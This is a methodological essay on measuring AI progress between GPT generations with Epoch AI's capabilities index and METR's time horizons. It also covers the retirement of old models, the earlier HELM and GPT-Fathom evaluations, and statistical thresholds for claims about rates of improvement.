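Epoch AI describes the resulting gains as a loose lower bound, reasoning that later versions of GPT-4 were better than the original. This is plausible for GPT-4 Turbo, which scores slightly above the original on the ECI. But the June 2023 version scores about 4 points below the March one, both in the extended index and in the 2026 data. The intervals overlap, so the June version may not have been weaker. If it was, the gains on GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 could be too large instead of too small.

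### Which GPT-3, which GPT-4 and which GPT-5

None of the four rows in the table uses the GPT-3 that OpenAI announced in 2020. Both text-davinci-001 and InstructGPT had further training to follow instructions. Obsolete argues that this training crossed an important threshold and made ChatGPT possible. Starting from either model leaves the gain from that training out of the GPT-3 to GPT-4 comparison, so the first two rows probably understate how far GPT-4 was ahead of the original. METR's davinci-002 is a base model, but it is a later replacement for the original GPT-3 and may be better or worse.

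The choice of GPT-4 version can also change the answer. With the June 2023 version, the gain on the extended index is 17 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 28 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, instead of 21 and 24. In the first version of METR's estimates, the November 2023 GPT-4 had a horizon of 8.6 minutes. Using that model, the horizon grows by a factor of 57 in the first step and 16 in the second, which makes the first step look far larger.

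GPT-5 has several settings for how much it reasons before answering. Ho and colleagues used the high setting, while METR's 137-minute figure is for the medium setting. At launch, the ECI fixed GPT-5 on medium at 150, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, but the extended table fixes GPT-5 on high at 150. A score of 150 therefore refers to different amounts of computation per question, and a comparison with GPT-4 should name the setting.

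The name "GPT-5" was partly a marketing decision. Wildeford reports a rumour that OpenAI considered giving it to GPT-4.5, o1 and o3. If o3 had received the name, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been 21.0 points on the extended index, compared with 21.2 for the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Version numbers don't mark equal increases in training either. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5, unlike earlier versions, used less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training a smaller model.

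### Points, ratios and pace

Steps on the ECI are measured in points because the scale's zero is arbitrary, which makes percentages meaningless. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger in points than the step from InstructGPT to GPT-4, although the percentage increase is slightly smaller (19% compared with 20%).

Time horizons have a true zero, so both differences and ratios make sense. GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes longer than GPT-3's, and GPT-5's was more than 2 hours longer than GPT-4's. The later step is about 25 times larger in minutes, even in the version where the earlier step has the larger ratio. Ratios are the usual choice because horizons have grown roughly exponentially.

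Epoch AI notes that a 5-point gain on the ECI roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that rule, the 21-point step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 equals about a 19-fold increase in time horizon, and the 24-point step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about a 29-fold increase. The first version of METR's time horizon gives 36-fold and 25-fold increases. Given the errors in both measures, they disagree less than their opposite rankings of the two steps suggest.

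GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, but GPT-5 came only 29 months after GPT-4, so the earlier step would have been larger even at a constant rate of improvement. If horizons had doubled every 207 days throughout, they would have grown 30-fold in the earlier step and 19-fold in the later one. In METR's first version, the earlier step was larger, but the horizon doubled slightly faster in the later one, every 187 days compared with every 198.

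The extended index shows the opposite pattern. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but slower, at 10 points a year against 19, if the earlier step starts with InstructGPT in January 2022. Using InstructGPT's score for the May 2020 GPT-3 would reduce the earlier rate to under 8 points a year, and progress would wrongly appear to have sped up.

Ball's comparison also depends on whether it considers the size or the pace of improvement. The index rose by 19.5 points from GPT-4 Turbo to o3, slightly less than from InstructGPT to GPT-4, but the later rise took 12 months.

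### Why GPT-5 seemed like a smaller step

Ho and colleagues offer two explanations for why their result conflicts with people's impressions. The first is that many more notable models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. By April 2025, o3 had covered 21 of the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people who had used o3 saw a gain of only 3 points when they moved to GPT-5.

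The scores of the leading models fit this explanation well. GPT-4 scored 7 points above GPT-3.5, the previous top scorer in the extended index, while GPT-5 scored only 1.3 points above o3-pro. The Decoder reports that the leading model on the index has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, with smaller but more frequent jumps. People who compared each model with the best one they already had were right that GPT-4 was the bigger surprise, but that comparison doesn't measure the improvement from one generation to the next.

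The second explanation is that the early scores are wrong. Ho and colleagues call their estimates for some of these models especially unreliable because the data are sparse. If text-davinci-001 was much weaker than estimated, the common impression could also be right about the generations. The first explanation has more support because it relies only on scores from 2022 onwards and would hold even if the second were also true.

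### What can be said responsibly

The data don't show which of the two steps was larger, but GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4. It scored about 24 points higher on the ECI, and its time horizon was 25 or 61 times as long. Epoch AI cautions that recent gains on these measures are concentrated in mathematics and programming, so claims about the size of this advance should be limited to such tasks.

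A comparison with GPT-3.5 is more reliable than one with GPT-3 and closer to what early ChatGPT users experienced. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 is larger than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 on the extended index (24 points against 7) and in both versions of the time horizon (25-fold against 9-fold, or 61-fold against 6-fold).

A comparison of the full generations should give the exact models, the measure and the uncertainty. For example, it could say that on Epoch AI's extended index, GPT-5 on its high setting scores 24 points above the March 2023 GPT-4, which scores 21 points above InstructGPT, but InstructGPT's score is too uncertain to show which gap is larger. A shorter version would have to leave out something that could reverse the answer.

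## Re-running old models and judging when the data suffice

The natural remedy for a score as uncertain as InstructGPT's is to test the model again. That requires the model's weights (its trained parameters) or a service that still runs the model. As of December 2026, outsiders have the following access to early models.

| Early models | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT, BLOOM | Download the weights, run any test and train the model further |
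| The original GPT-3, InstructGPT, text-davinci-001 to 003, code-davinci-002 | Nothing, since OpenAI has withdrawn them |
| Gopher, Chinchilla, GLaM, PaLM | Nothing, since DeepMind and Google never released them |

LLaMA, from February 2023, just misses the early period, but its weights are also available and it makes a useful bridge to later models.

GPT-2 is the only OpenAI model in the first row. OpenAI released no other open model until August 2025, according to *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025). Outsiders can't run any of the four models that led Epoch AI's extended index in 2021 and 2022. New tests can therefore improve the record of early models in general, but not the record of the frontier after GPT-2.

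### Retired models and promises to keep them

Code-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 base model trained on text and code, shows how abruptly access can end. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the model's shutdown date as 23 March 2023, three days after the notice, but also includes it among the models shut down on 4 January 2024. According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models*, customers who already used it through Microsoft kept access until 14 June 2024.

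*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), a project that collects text written by language models, did not sample the original GPT-3 while it was available and calls the model "probably lost forever". Outsiders can no longer use it, but OpenAI may still have the weights. OpenAI's chief scientist still thinks the model is worth testing, which suggests that the company has not deleted it.

OpenAI also set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the models that METR used in place of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It withdrew the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and the June 2023 version on 23 October. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) confirms the October date. OpenAI says it will withdraw GPT-5 on 11 December.

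This affects the Epoch Capabilities Index, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 set its scale. Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, so after 11 December nobody will be able to run either model on a new benchmark through the ordinary service. The existing scores remain valid, but Epoch AI will have to use other models to connect any new benchmark to the scale.

Biomedical research has the same problem. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of them, the developer had retired the model by publication or would do so within two years. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports a faster loss, with ten of the 15 models it named disappearing between its measurements in May and June 2026 and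 a check on 17 August.

Anthropic has made the clearest promise to keep old models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Models used only inside the company are covered if they were in significant use after the promise was made, so early research models may not be included.

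Keeping the weights doesn't give researchers access to them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that retiring models cuts off comparative studies, and says the company hopes to make past models available again at some point. So far the main exception is Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026 but researchers can still request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't commit to doing the same for other models.

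In some cases, OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to developers who want to use a model after its shutdown date. It has made no known promise to preserve weights. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report from October, describes a campaign asking OpenAI to release GPT-4o's weights or at least promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied.

### HELM: 30 models on the same tests

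Two earlier projects tested OpenAI's old models while they were still available. In 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues ran 30 models from 12 organisations on up to 42 test scenarios, 16 of them core, for *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). Before HELM, the average model had a published result on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and the original papers for Google's T5 and a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model had no test in common. HELM raised average coverage of the core scenarios to 96.0%.

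Every model received the same prompts, with five worked examples. The project made 4,939 runs, each of one model on one scenario. Runs on commercial models cost $38,001 in fees, and runs on downloadable models took about 19,500 GPU hours.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model overall. The Anthropic model ranked in the top three and rivalled a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size. Both text-davinci-002 and the Anthropic model had been trained to follow instructions, which suggested that this training helped a great deal. On GSM8K, code-davinci-002 scored 52.1% and text-davinci-002 scored 35.0%, while no other model scored above 16%.

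Two of HELM's findings matter for anyone planning a new test. Downloadable models were consistently less accurate than the best restricted ones, so a trend built from them would probably lie below the real frontier. The downloadable models were, however, the best at predicting text. GPT-NeoX-20B and OPT-175B were among the five with the fewest bits per byte on three collections of text, yet they were not the most accurate on the core scenarios. This is a warning against ranking models from different developers by text prediction alone. (GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B had an advantage on one of the three collections, The Pile, because their developer had trained them on it.)

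HELM's summary ranking can't measure the pace of progress. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) explains that the ranking uses a model's average win rate against the other models, so adding weak models to the list raises every other model's average. Scores on individual tests don't depend on which other models are on the list.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM) classes ten of its 30 models as downloadable, so only a third of them are open for anyone to re-run. It classes another 17 as commercial services and three as private models that their developers let Stanford test. Ten of the commercial models were OpenAI's, and the company has since withdrawn all of them. The other seven came from AI21 Labs and Cohere, which would have to supply the exact 2022 versions for anyone to repeat the results.

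The private models included Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the four frontier models from 2021 and 2022, so developers sometimes give researchers access to unreleased models. Stanford also published every prompt and answer, so researchers can still rescore the original GPT-3's answers even though nobody outside OpenAI can give it new prompts.

### GPT-Fathom: OpenAI's models under uniform settings

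A year later, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-Fathom*, tested OpenAI's models from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4, working quickly because OpenAI had announced the retirement of the older ones. They used more than 20 benchmarks and gave all the models the same number of examples on each. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Test | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
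|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (facts) | 37.3 | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 17.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| MMLU (exams) | 34.3 | 63.7 | 83.7 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 12.1 | 59.4 | 92.1 |
| WinoGrande (pronouns) | 48.0 | 70.6 | 86.7 |
| HellaSwag (endings) | 22.8 | 60.4 | 92.4 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.0 | 57.6 | 66.3 |

GPT-4 beat GPT-3 by a wide margin on nearly everything, but much of the improvement came before GPT-4. Code-davinci-002 scored 69.1% on MMLU, a gain of 35 points over GPT-3, compared with GPT-4's gain of 49 points over GPT-3.

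The sizes of some gains are misleading. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-3 on HellaSwag with one example in the prompt, it scored 22.8%, slightly worse than guessing. OpenAI had reported 78.1% for the same model, also with one example. The scores differ mainly because OpenAI compared the probabilities of the possible endings, while Zheng and colleagues had the model write its answer and then looked for the letter of an option.

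Zheng and colleagues chose written answers deliberately, because OpenAI's service didn't usually provide the probabilities they would otherwise have needed and because they consider following instructions an important ability in its own right. That choice is fair for a user who wants a usable answer, but it is a poor way to find out what a base model knows. The gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 on HellaSwag is 70 points in their results and 16 in OpenAI's.

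The two tests of factual knowledge are much less sensitive to this choice, because the model has to write an answer either way. GPT-3's score on Natural Questions was 17.8% here and 23.0% in OpenAI's own one-example run. But the style of an answer can still lower the score on these tests. InstructGPT scored 11.1% on WebQuestions, far below the GPT-3 model it came from, possibly because exact matching rejects a correct answer with extra words around it.

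GPT-Fathom also improves the comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM8K, where OpenAI had asked only GPT-4 to write out its reasoning. When both write out their reasoning, GPT-4's lead falls from 35 points to 33 over text-davinci-003, from late 2022, and to 14 over the March 2023 chat model. Which GPT-3.5 model is used therefore matters more here than the difference in prompting.

GPT-Fathom and HELM are both careful projects, but their scores aren't interchangeable. GPT-Fathom's GSM8K scores are higher than HELM's by 8 points for code-davinci-002 and 12 points for text-davinci-002.

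GPT-Fathom's main table has 16 models, and only LLaMA-65B and Llama 2-70B remain available. OpenAI has retired all 13 of its models in the table, and Zheng and colleagues had to copy the scores for Google's PaLM 2 because they had no access to it.

### Designing a new test

A new test of early models would have to rely on downloadable ones. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) shows that this is practical. It ran a standard evaluation harness on many of the most popular Hugging Face models and on recent releases, and published the results. To study the history of progress, researchers should instead choose models by release date, since popularity would probably favour newer ones.

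OPT-175B could stand in for the original GPT-3, which had the same number of parameters. Researchers can check this substitution using HELM, which ran both models on the same tests in 2022. If OPT-175B was weaker by a similar amount on most tests, researchers could correct for the difference. If the gap varied widely, they should not use OPT-175B as a substitute.

The early and later models should both score in the middle range of a test, roughly 10% to 90% after correcting for guessing. In GPT-Fathom's results, WebQuestions and Natural Questions meet this condition for GPT-3 and GPT-4. MMLU barely meets it, with corrected scores of 12% and 78%. HumanEval doesn't meet it, because GPT-3 solved none of the problems.

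No single test is likely to suit both GPT-2 and a model from 2026. A series of increasingly difficult tests can cover the range, provided that for each pair of neighbouring tests, some models take both and score in the middle range on each. Some questions should be new, so that models can't have seen them in training. The series should also test more than factual knowledge, because knowledge tests alone would miss progress in mathematics and programming.

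Matching two scales requires at least two bridge models of different ability, but with only two, researchers can't tell if one is unusual. Four or five from different developers would be safer. They should also be downloadable, so that researchers can run them on future tests. LLaMA-65B, Llama 2-70B and Llama 3-70B are possible choices for the years after 2022.

Evaluators should test each model twice, once with the methods in use when it came out and once with the best methods known today. In this invented example, the late model is new, so its two runs are the same.

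| | Methods at release | Present-day methods |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 40% | 55% |
| Late model | 80% | 80% |

The first column shows a gain of 40 points in what people could get from a model at the time, which is the right figure for claims about what users experienced. The second column shows that the late model is 25 points better when both get the best available help, which is the right figure for claims about the models themselves. The other 15 points come from people learning to use the early model better.

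Early models can't use every current method. Most of those in HELM could read only about 2,000 tokens at a time, and T5 only 512, which leaves little room for long reasoning or tool results. New models can also fail under old settings. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* describes a trial of 11 current models on one prompt, in which eight failed under a tight output limit but gave valid answers when the limit was raised. Some old settings are no longer available. The newest version of Anthropic's interface rejects any request that sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

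The second run is therefore fairer if researchers try the same set of methods on every model and use the best one for each than if they give every model identical settings. They should choose each model's method on separate practice questions, because picking the best of several scores on the test itself partly rewards luck.

A model's answers to individual questions are the most valuable records to keep. They allow others to correct scoring mistakes, remove leaked questions and estimate each question's difficulty, even after the model is no longer available.

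The exact version matters just as much. In GPT-Fathom, the March, June and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 scored 82.2%, 68.7% and 56.1% on word problems in ten languages, so a table that said only "GPT-4" could be wrong by 26 points. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend giving the full version name, but warn that a company may change a model without changing its name. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) is stricter. It generally doesn't count a model behind a commercial service as stable unless the provider guarantees the whole system will stay the same. For a downloadable model, it asks for at least a link and the date of download.

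### What more questions can and can't fix

The standard error of a test score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. If a model gets half of 500 questions right, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points.

If two such models were tested on different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be 3.2 points, so the gap would have to exceed about 6 points to be clearly more than chance. Testing both on the same questions cancels out some of the chance variation. If exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of the questions, a gap of about 4 points is enough.

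With 5,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.7 points. That would help when comparing two models with close scores on one test, but it does little to improve a general measure of progress. On a curve with a slope of 1, an error of 2.2 points at 50% equals about two months of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year. But a model's real score on a benchmark typically differs by about 10 points from what its general capability predicts, which equals nearly nine months of progress. Adding questions of the same kind would not remove most of that difference. Only results from other tests can show whether the model is strong in general or just good at that benchmark.

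More questions also can't fill gaps in time. The standard error of a trend's slope is

s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where s is the typical distance of the models from the line, tᵢ is each model's release date and t̄ is the average date. In Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis, the frontier models lay about 3.3 index points from the two fitted lines. With that scatter, five models spread evenly over four years give a standard error of 1.0 points a year. The same five models squeezed into five months, like most of the early models in the extended index, give about 10 points a year, roughly as large as the rate itself.

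Testing more models is a poor substitute for covering a longer period. It would take 28 models over two years to match the standard error from five models over four years.

### A checklist for sufficient data

These thresholds assume that the scores have already passed the checks for comparable conditions.

| | Ranking two models | Estimating a rate | Detecting a change of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
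| Models | The two named in the claim | 5 frontier models | 5 frontier models on each side of the date |
| Period | Any | 4 years | 2 years on each side |
| Scores between 10% and 90% after correcting for guessing | 5 tests that both models took | 4 for each model | 4 for each model |
| Bridges between test sets | None | At least 2, at different levels | At least 2, at different levels |
| Final check | Same winner on all 5 tests | Removing any one model changes the rate by less than a third | Under 10% false alarms in a simulation of the same data |

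Nearly all of these numbers are reasoned proposals rather than established standards. The minimum of four usable scores is Epoch AI's rule for its own index. The other minimums come from simple arithmetic or from judgement about how much error is tolerable.

The ranking rule is based on how often one model or the other would win all five tests by chance. If the two were equally good and the tests were independent, this would happen about 6% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the true figure is higher. For a narrower claim, such as "better at word problems", one good test is enough if the gap between the models' scores is more than twice its standard error.

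With five models over four years, the estimated rate would have a 95% margin of about 3.3 points a year either way. A result of 10 points a year would then mean between about 7 and 13, which is precise enough to be useful. This assumes the early scores are as accurate as recent ones, but so far they have been less accurate.

Detecting a change in slope is harder because the slopes before and after it both contain errors. With five models over two years on each side of the date, the slopes would have to differ by about 7 points a year, so a jump from 8 to 16 would be just large enough. This calculation assumes that the analyst chose the date beforehand, for example the release of the first reasoning model. An analyst who searches the data for the best date needs a larger difference or more models.

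Published simulations cover only the detection of a change in rate, and they don't give a minimum number of models. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, the rate of false alarms was still high even with 40 or more models a year. Analysts should therefore simulate a constant rate of progress, using the real release dates and gaps in the table, and count how often their method finds a speedup that isn't there. The 10% limit for false alarms is also a proposal, and someone using the result to justify an expensive decision might want 5%.

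### What to report when the data fall short

When the data fail a threshold, a very low or very high score can still give a bound worth reporting. GPT-3 solved none of HumanEval's 164 problems in GPT-Fathom. If its true success rate had been above 1.8%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of failing them all. GPT-4 scored 66.3%, so on a curve with a slope of 1 the gap between them was probably at least 4.7 units. These scores give no upper limit on the gap, because a much weaker model than GPT-3 would also have scored zero. The bound applies only to this test and these conditions, in which the models saw no worked examples.

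Sometimes the data suffice for a shorter period. If the scores are reliable only from March 2023, the analyst should estimate the rate from then on and put that date in the headline claim. Extending the line back to 2019 would assume that the earlier rate was the same, which those scores can't show.

When an estimate is possible but poor, the range is more useful than the central figure. Suppose progress ran at 16 points a year recently and at 10 earlier, but the earlier rate could be 8 points higher or lower. The central figures give a speedup of 1.6 times, but the range runs from a slight slowdown to an eightfold speedup, so the direction of the change is unknown.

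If there is no usable way to link scores on the early and late tests, the analyst should not estimate the rate of improvement. The analyst can help more by naming the missing measurement, such as one early model's score on a particular later test, and saying who could still supply it.
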